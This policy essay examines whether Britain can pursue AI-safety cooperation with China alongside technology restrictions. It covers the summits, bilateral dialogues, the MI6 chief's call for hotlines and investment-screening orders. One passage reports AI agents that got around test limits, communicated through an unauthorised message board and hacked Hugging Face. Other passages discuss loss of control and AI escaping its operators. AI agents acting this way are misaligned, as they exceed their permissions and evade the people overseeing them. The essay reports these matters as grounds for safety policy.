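# Whether Britain can cooperate with China on AI safety while competing on AI technology

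## The two policies and how they could collide

The United Kingdom has two policies towards China on artificial intelligence. Since November 2023, when it invited Chinese officials to the Bletchley summit on AI safety, it has talked to Beijing about the worst harms AI might cause. It also uses investment and export laws to keep some British technology from Chinese buyers and laboratories. Both policies involve the same technology, many of the same experts and the same Chinese government, so it is unclear whether Britain can pursue one without undermining the other.

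The question became more pressing in late 2026. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China and the United States. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants its members to agree what he calls a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office set out four aims for it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check the developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The G20 works by consensus, so the compact needs China's agreement.

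### What "AI safety" covers

Here, "AI safety" concerns only catastrophic risk from frontier AI, though people use the term for anything from biased hiring software to human extinction. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance that these models cause mass harm, either because someone misuses them or because their operators lose control of them.

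AI could be misused for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A model might guide someone with little laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen or toxic agent, or it might find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Britain's recent experience is with cyber attacks. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Some of the rise, though probably not all of it, may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Burnham's office also suspects that AI tools enabled a November attack that forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, though investigators had not finished their work when it said so.

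Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Nothing on record fully meets that definition, but an incident in July 2026 came close enough to worry Parliament. Several AI agents from the American company OpenAI got around the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the incident with the government in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough.

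The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has since given a gloomier general assessment in its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Companies now use AI to build their next models, and the directors believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

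These harms cross borders. A pathogen spreads with travellers, and an attacker can run malicious code from anywhere. Open-weight models cross borders too, because anyone can download, run and modify them, and their makers cannot recall them after release. Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

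That result covers only hacking skill, and the gap may differ in biology or chemistry. But even if Britain persuaded every American laboratory to withhold a dangerous cyber capability, on these figures a model that anyone can download might offer something similar about half a year later, unless Chinese developers also held back. Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, made a similar point in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Because developers distribute capable models openly, Narayan (2026) said, it is "impossible to be an isolated island".

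### What Britain competes with

Britain cannot compete with China as the United States does. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London but belongs to an American company. No British-owned firm makes a model that rivals the best American or Chinese ones.

In October 2024 Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, and Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the American Aspen Institute, gathered officials, security specialists and academics in London to discuss what competing with China on AI could mean for Britain. According to the published summary, Britain "cannot outcompete China" in developing technologies such as AI, trails on computing power and data, and cannot outspend China on research. The participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so readers cannot tell who held which view. They met before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the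 industry in early 2025, which is unlikely to have made them more optimistic.

The participants did find strengths. British universities attract researchers from around the world, though the country struggles to keep them. Britain's capital markets, talent and willingness to let firms test products under a regulator's supervision create good conditions for new companies. The group's model of success was Arm, the chip designer that grew out of collaboration between industry and academics in Cambridge. A Japanese group bought Arm in 2016, which suggests that such companies are hard to keep. The participants also rated Britain highly as a convener, a country whose invitations other governments accept.

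AISI's skill at testing models belongs on the same list. Few governments can judge for themselves what a frontier model can do, and Burnham has called the institute "a global asset".

For Britain, then, competing largely means keeping its researchers, young companies, know-how and reputation as a host. This helps to explain why so much of the policy consists of restrictions. It also means that the two policies overlap from the start, because the testing skill and convening power Britain would bring to cooperation with China are among the few advantages it has to protect.

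### AISI and the ministers responsible for AI

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's government renamed it in 2025, saying that it would focus on security risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and not on bias or free speech. Its main tool is the safety evaluation, a test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. In a cyber evaluation, for example, testers give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how far it gets.

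Narayan put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the government did not say how much of that would go to AISI.

The institute also has agreements with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and with Singapore's institute, and it coordinates an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that it shares information on AI capabilities "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries, without saying which. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in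 Miami in December 2026.

In July 2026, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. Narayan works across the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

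AISI's own place in government is less clear. Its website still lists it under the abolished department, but the Cabinet Office announced its new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Foreign Office, under Ed Miliband, is responsible for China policy, so a conflict between the two policies would involve more than one department, and Burnham might well have to settle it.

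### The formula for dealing with China

British ministers describe their China policy in a set phrase that no longer mentions competing. In January 2025 the government spoke of "cooperating where we can, competing where we need to and challenging where we must", as Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025) records. A year later, a Foreign Office minister's answer promised to "co-operate where we can and challenge where we must", according to Parallel Parliament's *China* (2026).

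The two-part slogan no longer mentioned competition. Chris Bryant, a minister, told a committee that he slightly disagreed with the slogan and that Britain also needed to "compete where we must", according to evidence on the UK Parliament website. His example was services exports rather than AI.

Burnham's government has loosened the wording again. In September 2026 the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs, in UK Parliament's *China* (2026), that Britain was "cooperating with China where we can, to address global challenges" and "acting firmly to protect our national security, economic resilience and values". The word "compete" is still missing, although protecting economic resilience partly overlaps with competing. Elmore gave climate, international development, global health and trade as examples of subjects for cooperation. He did not mention AI, but he did not rule it out.

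The formula depends on officials being able to sort subjects into two categories, cooperation and protection. AI safety is hard to sort because a single meeting about it may fall into both.

### Four ways the separation could fail

Sharing safety work may also spread AI capabilities. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, testers have to get the best possible performance from it, and their methods can also make the model more useful for other purposes. Researchers call this capability spillover. For example, a British team might show Chinese colleagues how it gets a model to complete a long hacking task, and someone in China might then use the method to build a better hacking tool. British officials already have similar worries about science in general. When the science minister Patrick Vallance went to China to promote joint research, his department said he would also raise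 concerns about data, intellectual property and technology transfer, according to Times Higher Education's *Vallance targets 'mutually beneficial' research with China trip*.

Either government may use linkage, making progress on one subject depend on concessions on another. In a call with Miliband on 24 November 2026, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, backed Britain's G20 presidency and also asked for an "open approach" to Chinese companies, as Xinhua reported in *China to promote mature, steady and sustainable development of ties with Britain* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and its account does not make the support conditional on the request, so the call shows only how linkage could begin. Wang had already urged Miliband in July to avoid "imposing security implications on economic and trade issues", an objection to the basis of the restrictive policy, according to Xinhua's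 *Chinese FM urges Britain to avoid imposing security implications* (2026). President Xi Jinping named technology among the fields for joint work when he first spoke to Burnham, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026). London could also use linkage, for instance by withholding AISI's help until Beijing made concessions on another subject.

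Another worry is that engagement would improve Beijing's standing. If British and Chinese ministers signed a safety text in Manchester, the Chinese government could present itself as responsible with AI while its police went on using the technology to watch its citizens. This problem would arise even if neither side shared technical secrets and both meant every promise in the text.

Finally, Washington may force Britain to choose by threatening to end AISI's early access to American models unless AISI stops discussing test methods with Chinese institutes. The threat would be serious because the models AISI most needs to examine are mostly American.

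Burnham is trying to stay close to both sides. At the United Nations in September 2026 he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States and, in the same speech, pressed for global AI rules that President Trump rejects, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*. He has pitched Britain as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026) put it in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, but the defence partnership may make that role hard to keep up. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements inside Burnham's own government among the gaps London has to bridge. Participants at the 2024 London meeting cited the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese company that Britain barred from its 5G networks in 2020 after American sanctions, as proof of how little room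 Britain has. Washington's position may yet shift, as Burnham noted in November that Trump himself had used the word "guardrails".

### The two main positions

Supporters of engagement argue that Britain and China share an interest in preventing AI catastrophes. The Chinese government would gain nothing from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off, and it has its own reasons to want Chinese models under control. Some people at the London meeting therefore suggested seeking a "common cause" with China on AI safety in particular. Supporters add that Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so safety standards that exclude China would leave much of the risk unaddressed. They think Britain can discuss how to test and contain dangerous systems without giving China the means to build them.

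Opponents of cooperation doubt that Beijing keeps AI safety separate from technological competition, even if London does. The Conservative MP Julian Lewis, speaking about espionage and universities in *Home Affairs* (2025), called China "a bad faith actor" whose technique is to "buy influence and build dependency". Applied to AI, the argument is that Chinese officials will use safety talks to gain useful methods and international respect while changing little at home. Opponents also point out that Chinese laboratories and universities answer to a party-state that can pass civilian research to its military. They would rather Britain agreed its standards with allies and shared its expertise only with them.

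## British and Chinese official talks on AI risk since 2023

British and Chinese officials have met about AI in several settings since November 2023, and most of the meetings led to a published text. These texts offer a rough check on the two positions. If the shared interest in avoiding catastrophe is strong, the two governments should have named the danger in writing and then acted on it. If Beijing uses the talks mainly for show, the texts should be friendly and few results should have followed. Friendly texts and few results could also mean that neither side has tried very hard.

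### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, had criticised the invitation. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to include trying to talk to every leading AI power (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

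On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in issuing the Bletchley Declaration. It is probably still the clearest statement on catastrophic AI risk that Britain and China have both signed. The signatories wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and named cyber security and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. They also worried about "issues of control", meaning that a model might not do what its makers intend.

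The Bletchley Declaration's commitments were much weaker than its warnings about AI risk. Governments agreed to identify risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them, write their own national policies and support an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research. The declaration set no deadlines and no way to check whether governments had kept their commitments.

Wu's own speech was less conciliatory. He defended the open release of AI models, which suits Chinese developers and worries people who fear misuse. He also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as an allusion to US export controls on advanced chips, which the US had tightened two weeks earlier. If Drexel was right, a Chinese official brought technology restrictions into the safety talks on their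 first day. This was not linkage, however, because Wu attached no condition to China's signature.

China helped to describe the risks of AI at the summit, but the British government did not invite it to the session with the most practical consequences. Sunak chaired that session on the second day for like-minded governments and the heads of AI companies. Ten countries and the EU agreed there with firms including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that governments should help to test new models before and after release. AISI's early access to American models grew out of that understanding. No Chinese company took part in it, although Alibaba and Tencent had sent people to the summit.

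### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. China was not part of the leaders' session, which had much the same members as Sunak's second-day group. A Chinese delegation attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the closing statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. One example was a model that gives meaningful help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Thresholds were the natural next step after Bletchley because they specify when a developer has to act. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did join 15 other developers in promising to publish plans for managing severe risks.

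Britain and China reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. China signed the closing statement along with about 60 other governments and organisations, while Britain and the United States refused. Keir Starmer's government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with the harder questions of national security. The signatories praised Bletchley but did not repeat its warning of catastrophic harm, so the text was softer than the one China had signed in 2023. Britain refused to sign partly for that reason, though it may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. RUSI, a London defence institute, concluded in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the summits might no longer do the job Bletchley's organisers had intended. It recommended a narrower approach centred on security risks, with other countries acting as bridges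 between the major powers.

The Indian hosts of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, cared most about access to AI and its economic benefits, especially for poorer countries. More than 80 governments, including Britain, China and the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration whose passages on security were general. Britain and China have agreed fairly easily on texts of that kind, but at these summits they have agreed on a specific warning about catastrophe only once, in 2023.

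### The scientific report and the network of institutes

Two lasting projects came out of the first summits, and China's part in them differs sharply.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what harm it might cause. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI runs its secretariat. Around 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University served as senior advisers. The report covers biological and cyber misuse and loss of control at length.

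The report is limited evidence of cooperation between governments, because its advisers comment on drafts without committing the states that nominated them, and its writers make no policy recommendations. Still, Chinese and British experts read the same evidence on the worst risks and helped to produce a report that anyone can use. The report also disclosed very little sensitive information, because its writers worked mainly from published research.

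The other project is the network of government bodies that test AI. According to the think tank CEPA, its founding members in 2024 were Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. China was not included, although the Bletchley text had described an "internationally inclusive" research network. China had no equivalent institute at the time, but it has since set one up, as have Germany, Brazil and Israel, so the lack of one is now a weaker explanation for its absence. A better explanation is probably that members compare methods for testing models, which is where capability spillover is most likely.

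### The Beijing dialogue of May 2025

British and Chinese officials attended the summits alongside dozens of others, but direct talks about AI between the two governments took longer to become public. In January 2025 Lord St John of Bletso asked about AI governance during a Lords debate on the UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue, a regular meeting on trade and finance. Spencer Livermore, a Treasury minister, consulted officials and replied by letter. Livermore (2025) mentioned AISI and its American partner, the Bletchley and Paris summits, the G7, the G20, the United Nations and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, but not talks with China. This is only weak evidence that there were none, since he was summarising another department's work, but the letter would have been an obvious place to mention them.

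On 20 May 2025, officials held a China-UK Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, described in the Chinese readout, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). The co-chairs were Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, the British Foreign Office director in charge of science and technology. China's participants came from the state planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. Britain's came from the technology department, the Cabinet Office, the Department for Business and Trade and the British embassy.

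This was a serious list of participants for a first meeting. Sun's department deals with weapons and international security, so Beijing did not treat the subject as purely commercial. The ministry did not say whether the British technology department's team included anyone from AISI, which was then part of that department.

The reported content was much blander. Officials discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and each other's policies, and supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation". They agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance, to help developing countries build capacity, and to advance the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. The compact's main practical measures on AI were a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on governance. The readout uses the word "safe" once, in a phrase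 about the "sound, safe, and orderly development" of AI. The ministry did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control.

The Chinese readout is limited evidence of what the two sides discussed, because it contains only what one government chose to publish. It reflects China's long-standing preference for discussing AI at the UN and its habit of speaking for developing countries. Officials could have spent the whole afternoon on engineered pathogens without the readout mentioning it. *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, follows the ministry's account closely and so adds no independent support. The readout does show that the Chinese side did not want, or did not think it necessary, to put catastrophic risk on the public record of its dialogue with Britain, 18 months after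 signing a declaration that named it.

The UN set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025, but it would almost certainly have done so without a meeting between Sun and Jones.

### Whether the dialogue met again in 2026

*China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), a notice from the regulatory news service MLex dated 20 May 2026, reports that the two countries held an AI dialogue in Beijing that day. This looks like a second round, but nearly every other detail matches the meeting of 20 May 2025: the co-chairs, the four Chinese bodies in the same order, the British departments, the embassy and the sequence of conclusions.

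There is a decent case that the notice was misdated. MLex gave Jones the same title that CGTN gave him in 2025, and called Sun the head of arms control. By 7 July 2026 Sun had a new title, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). He might have acquired it in the seven weeks between, or held both posts at once, so the change of title is only a hint. It would also be a coincidence for the dialogue to fall on exactly the same date.

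However, some evidence suggests that the meeting did take place in 2026. MLex placed it on a Wednesday, which is correct for 2026, whereas the 2025 meeting took place on a Tuesday. A recycled announcement would probably have kept the old weekday, unless an editor or software worked it out from the wrong date. The time of MLex's notice, 12:37 in Beijing, would also suit a morning meeting, whereas in 2025 the ministry issued its English readout just before midnight. Annual dialogues often recur in the same month with the same people, and diplomats readily reuse wording.

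Without an official Chinese or British announcement from May 2026, one round of talks is certain and a second is only possible. Whether the second round took place matters for judging if the channel is still active, but less for judging what it has produced, because MLex's summary contains no commitment beyond those of 2025. If the second round took place, it came within days of a report in *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters* (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026) that Beijing and Washington had agreed to start their own AI dialogue.

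### Leaders and ministers in 2026

Starmer met Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang in Beijing in January 2026, on the first visit by a British prime minister in eight years. The two sides signed 12 cooperation documents. Caixin Global's *Starmer Hails ‘Real Progress’ on U.K.-China Ties With Key Deals* (2026) lists their subjects as trade, food and farming, culture, market regulation and law enforcement. China also halved its tariff on whisky, and the governments agreed to resume a bilateral security dialogue.

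AI safety does not appear among those subjects, although the list comes from a machine-written digest that might have skipped a minor item. AI did come up in a business deal, in which the British company Octopus Energy agreed to a joint venture to bring AI-driven power trading to China. The security dialogue could in principle cover AI risk, but Caixin's account does not indicate that anyone planned this.

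The next high-level meeting was the 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue on 2 June, between Wang Yi and Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026) again gives only the Chinese side. Cooper reportedly offered deeper cooperation in "trade, finance, energy, artificial intelligence, climate change and other fields". Wang asked for a non-discriminatory environment for Chinese companies and for Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way". AI was one item in a list of mostly economic subjects, and Wang's complaint about security concerned the restrictions. The ministry did not mention AI safety or a dialogue on AI held two weeks earlier.

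Cooper did discuss the subject elsewhere in China. Shaoshan Liu, who directs research on robotics and AI at an institute in Shenzhen, recalled talking to her there. Liu (2026) writes in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* of coming away thinking that AI was no longer only a technological race. Their conversation did not commit either government to anything.

These meetings suggest that AI safety became a lower priority, or at least dropped out of the published agenda, while relations in general improved. That is a small problem for supporters of engagement, because better relations ought to make it easier to discuss catastrophic risk, and on this evidence the two governments used them mostly to discuss tariffs and trade.

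### The MI6 chief's request

The most specific British proposal to date came from Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6. On 5 December 2026 she told the Doha Forum in Qatar that Britain had to work with China to keep humans in control of AI, and that Beijing had "a valuable voice" on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). She named two things on which the countries could cooperate without settling their other disputes: "we can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting", as quoted in Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026) paraphrases her as also asking developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine models before release.

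Metreweli's speech centred on catastrophic risk. MI6 is watching for AI that helps people develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, attack critical infrastructure or break the cryptography on which the economy relies. She described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as "imminent", and wanted safeguards in place before capabilities outran human control. She gave a practical reason for including China, which was that a "model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (AsiaOne, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026).

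A hotline would give British officials a named person in China to ask in an emergency. If an AI agent running on servers in China started to disrupt British hospitals, they would need to know within hours whether they were facing an attack by the Chinese state, a criminal or a system that had escaped its operators, and whether someone in China could switch the servers off. Incident reporting would work more slowly. Each side would describe serious failures to the other in an agreed format, so that British engineers could look for a fault that Chinese engineers had already found.

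Neither incident reporting nor a hotline requires Britain to show China how it tests models, so both are easier to defend than joint evaluations. But a detailed incident report can reveal a weakness before everyone has fixed it, and a government might use a hotline to deny an attack it had ordered.

Another difficulty is that governments depend on companies for much of the information they would share. Chatham House (2026) had recommended diplomatic back-channels on AI in March, comparing them with the "red phones" of the Cold War and the networks that cyber security agencies already use. It also pointed out that private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A British official with a direct line to Beijing may have little to report if the developer has not told the government what happened, and the same is presumably true of the Chinese official.

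Metreweli's support counts for more than a trade minister's would, because her agency, MI6, spies on China among other countries and she has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. In the same speech, she repeated that China posed a security challenge to Britain. But she was speaking at a conference, and Europeans TODAY noted that she announced no agreement or timetable.

### Singer's proposal for narrow engagement

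In October 2024, as the then foreign secretary David Lammy set off for Beijing, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued that AI safety was one of the few subjects on which British and Chinese security interests matched. Neither government wants terrorists to have help with a bioweapon or powerful AI systems to deceive their developers. Singer's paper, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, also cited calls by Li Qiang and Wang Yi for measures against loss of human control, and the Communist Party's main policy meeting that summer, which had tied AI safety to national security.

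Singer set out three steps from a statement by leading Western and Chinese scientists. Governments should first agree on emergency preparedness, including a way to convene their safety authorities and a minimum set of precautions. They should then build a framework for halting work on models that reach a certain level of risk. Finally, they should fund independent research on safety and on verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement). Singer thought these steps were unlikely to increase China's offensive capabilities or reveal what Western governments know.

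He also wanted limits on cooperation. He argued that Britain should stay away from Chinese rules that require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and should check in advance whether any technical exchange could improve Chinese AI. He thought British experts could already do these checks.

Progress since then has fallen well short of Singer's proposal. In December 2026 Metreweli was still asking for a hotline, which belongs to the first step. The closest match to the second step is the Seoul work on thresholds, but China did not sign it and it came before Singer's proposal. For the third step, Chinese experts contribute to the independent International AI Safety Report, but its writers review evidence and do not develop verification methods. The two governments have stayed within Singer's limits, mainly because they have announced no technical exchange that could have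 broken them.

It remains unclear why so little happened. Singer assumed that a narrow agenda would be politically possible even when trust was low. His critics could answer that China was willing to talk about AI but not to make specific commitments, which would fit the Seoul and Beijing texts. But Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, kept China out of the testing session and published few proposals aimed at Beijing before Metreweli's. The public documents do not show that Britain made a serious offer, so there is no basis for saying that China rejected one.

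### The G20 route

Burnham's government now hopes to achieve through the G20 what direct talks with China have not. B.T.'s Danish report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) describes Burnham's promise at the UN in September 2026 to work towards common global principles and standards that would secure the transparency and access governments need. By 30 November, this plan had become the Manchester Compact. Burnham was by then warning that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

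Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, the risk that the Beijing readout left out, and adds that it "needs the US and China on board". The G20 includes both countries, unlike the network of safety institutes.

Judging by past behaviour, China may be easier to bring into the compact than the United States. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and Wang Yi has backed Britain's presidency. The United States refused the Paris text, and Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The compact might avoid that objection, because its published aims do not obviously require a new international organisation and existing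 bodies such as AISI could carry out the independent checks.

The bigger danger is probably that the search for consensus will dilute the compact. The texts that Britain, China and the United States have all endorsed since 2023 have been general. A compact that merely affirmed human control would go about as far as the Bletchley Declaration did, while one with a working duty to report incidents would go further than anything Britain and China have signed together. Ministers have not yet shown which they intend. When the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked which aspects of AI security the presidency would put first, the Foreign Office promised details after the Miami summit, according to the UK Parliament website.

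### What the talks have delivered

Apart from statements, Britain and China have both contributed to one lasting product, the International AI Safety Report, alongside some 30 other countries. They have also opened one direct channel on AI, which has certainly met once and may have met twice. The published accounts of their meetings contain no mention of a hotline, an incident-reporting arrangement, a joint safety evaluation, a shared risk threshold or jointly funded research on verification. Officials may have agreed to some of these privately, since governments do not always publicise their emergency contacts. A working hotline is the least likely, because the head of MI6 would have had little reason to ask for one in public if it already existed.

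## British restrictions on Chinese access to technology, and their effect on the talks

British restrictions may be part of the reason the talks produced so little. A rule could hinder cooperation directly, by making it illegal to show Chinese officials something a joint project needed, or indirectly, if Beijing resented the rule enough to cooperate less. The text of the rules is the best guide to the direct effect, and the order of events is the best available guide to Beijing's reaction.

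### Investment screening

Since January 2022 the National Security and Investment Act 2021 has let ministers review purchases of companies, assets and technology on security grounds. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than a quarter of a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The AI category covers only companies that develop AI to identify objects, people or events, to run advanced robots or to protect computer systems. Ministers can also "call in" a deal for a full security assessment when notification was not required, usually up to five years after the deal closed. They may then make a binding final order that sets conditions on the deal, forbids it or unwinds it, as the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains.

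The part of the act that matters most for safety cooperation is its definition of an asset, which includes "ideas, information or techniques" of economic value. Anyone who acquires a right to use such know-how counts as gaining control of it. An agreement that let a Chinese institute use a British laboratory's unpublished testing tools could therefore fall under the act even if nobody bought any shares. The parties would not have to notify the government, but ministers could call in the agreement for review.

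The government plans to redraw the AI category, including which kinds of model testing it covers. In a consultation that closed in October 2025, some respondents wanted the rules to cover only sensitive testing, such as safety and security testing of frontier models. In the government's March 2026 response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), ministers agreed to exclude routine business testing and concentrate on testing that bears directly on national security. If the final regulations do this, a Chinese buyer of a British company that tests frontier models would have to ask permission first. Ministers would be treating safety testing as a technology to protect while Burnham offers AISI's testing skill to other countries.

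The act applies to buyers from every country, including Britain, but Chinese buyers get far more attention than their numbers would predict. In the year to March 2025, deals with links to China made up less than 2% of notifications but 32% of call-ins, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. The government received 1,143 notifications and called in about 49 deals, so fewer than 23 notifications and about 16 call-ins had a Chinese link. On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the Chinese-linked notifications went to a full assessment, compared with fewer than one in twenty overall. The true share is probably lower, because call-ins can include deals that nobody notified.

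Ministers rarely block deals outright. They blocked one in the year to March 2026 and eight between January 2022 and September 2026, according to *UK Investment Screening* (2026), a review by the law firm BCLP.

### The Manchester vision chip

The first deal that ministers blocked under the act is also the one closest to AI research. It involved two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, that the University of Manchester had designed. An ordinary camera sends each image to a separate processor, but these sensors have a small processor in every pixel and can do some of the recognition themselves. This saves time and power in machines that have to react to what they see. Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the technology could enable a new generation of autonomous robots.

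The university agreed to license the technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could have developed, manufactured and sold products based on it. According to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022), the parties did not have to notify the government because the deal covered an asset rather than a company, but somebody did so voluntarily. On 20 July 2022 the business secretary blocked the transfer. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) gave the reasons that the technology had both civilian and military uses and could help to build "defence or technological capabilities" that might endanger Britain.

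Because of the words "or technological", ministers only had to show that the chip might strengthen a capability that could present a risk, not that it would end up in a weapon. Someone could make the same argument against sharing a good method for getting the best performance out of a frontier model.

Six months later ministers amended the order. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) clarified what the university had to require of its employees and let it share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed. The ban on the licence remained in place. A joint safety project could run on the same terms, with a general ban on transfer and ministerial consent for each item the two teams needed to share.

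### FTDI and the orders since 2024

Ministers can undo purchases made before the act took effect, as they did with the chip company FTDI (Future Technology Devices International). A British holding company with investors linked to the Chinese state bought 80.2% of FTDI in December 2021, a few weeks before the act took effect. Ministers called the purchase in for review in November 2023, and their order to sell the stake took effect on 5 November 2024. They feared that British chip designs would pass to China and that the owner could use FTDI to disrupt critical infrastructure, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK court confirms high bar to challenging government's FDI decisions*. The holding company challenged the order in court and lost. In July 2026 ministers allowed another buyer, Willow Vision, to take the shares on conditions.

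FTDI's best-known products are chips that connect devices to computers over USB, so the case has little to do with training large models. The later Chinese cases have even less to do with it. In August 2025 ministers made an order against a joint venture that would have given a Chinese company graphene know-how from the British firm Versarien. In June 2026 they stopped Shenzhen HYT, a partly state-owned telecoms company, from buying TTG, which supplies radio communications to the emergency services. On 23 November 2026 they made another order, on the rights to TTG's know-how, listed in the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition by Simcomm Science & Technology Co., Limited* (2026).

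Ministers have also used the act on a research partnership. In June 2024 they made an order on a joint energy technology institute that the University of Liverpool was setting up with Pinggao, a Chinese electrical equipment maker. According to the Cabinet Office's *Joint venture between the University of Liverpool and Pinggao Group Ltd* (2024), they revoked the order in November 2025.

None of the final orders on the government's list involves a company that develops general-purpose AI models or concerns AI safety research. The act could apply to a joint safety project, but ministers have not yet had reason to use it on one.

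### Export controls and the vetting of researchers

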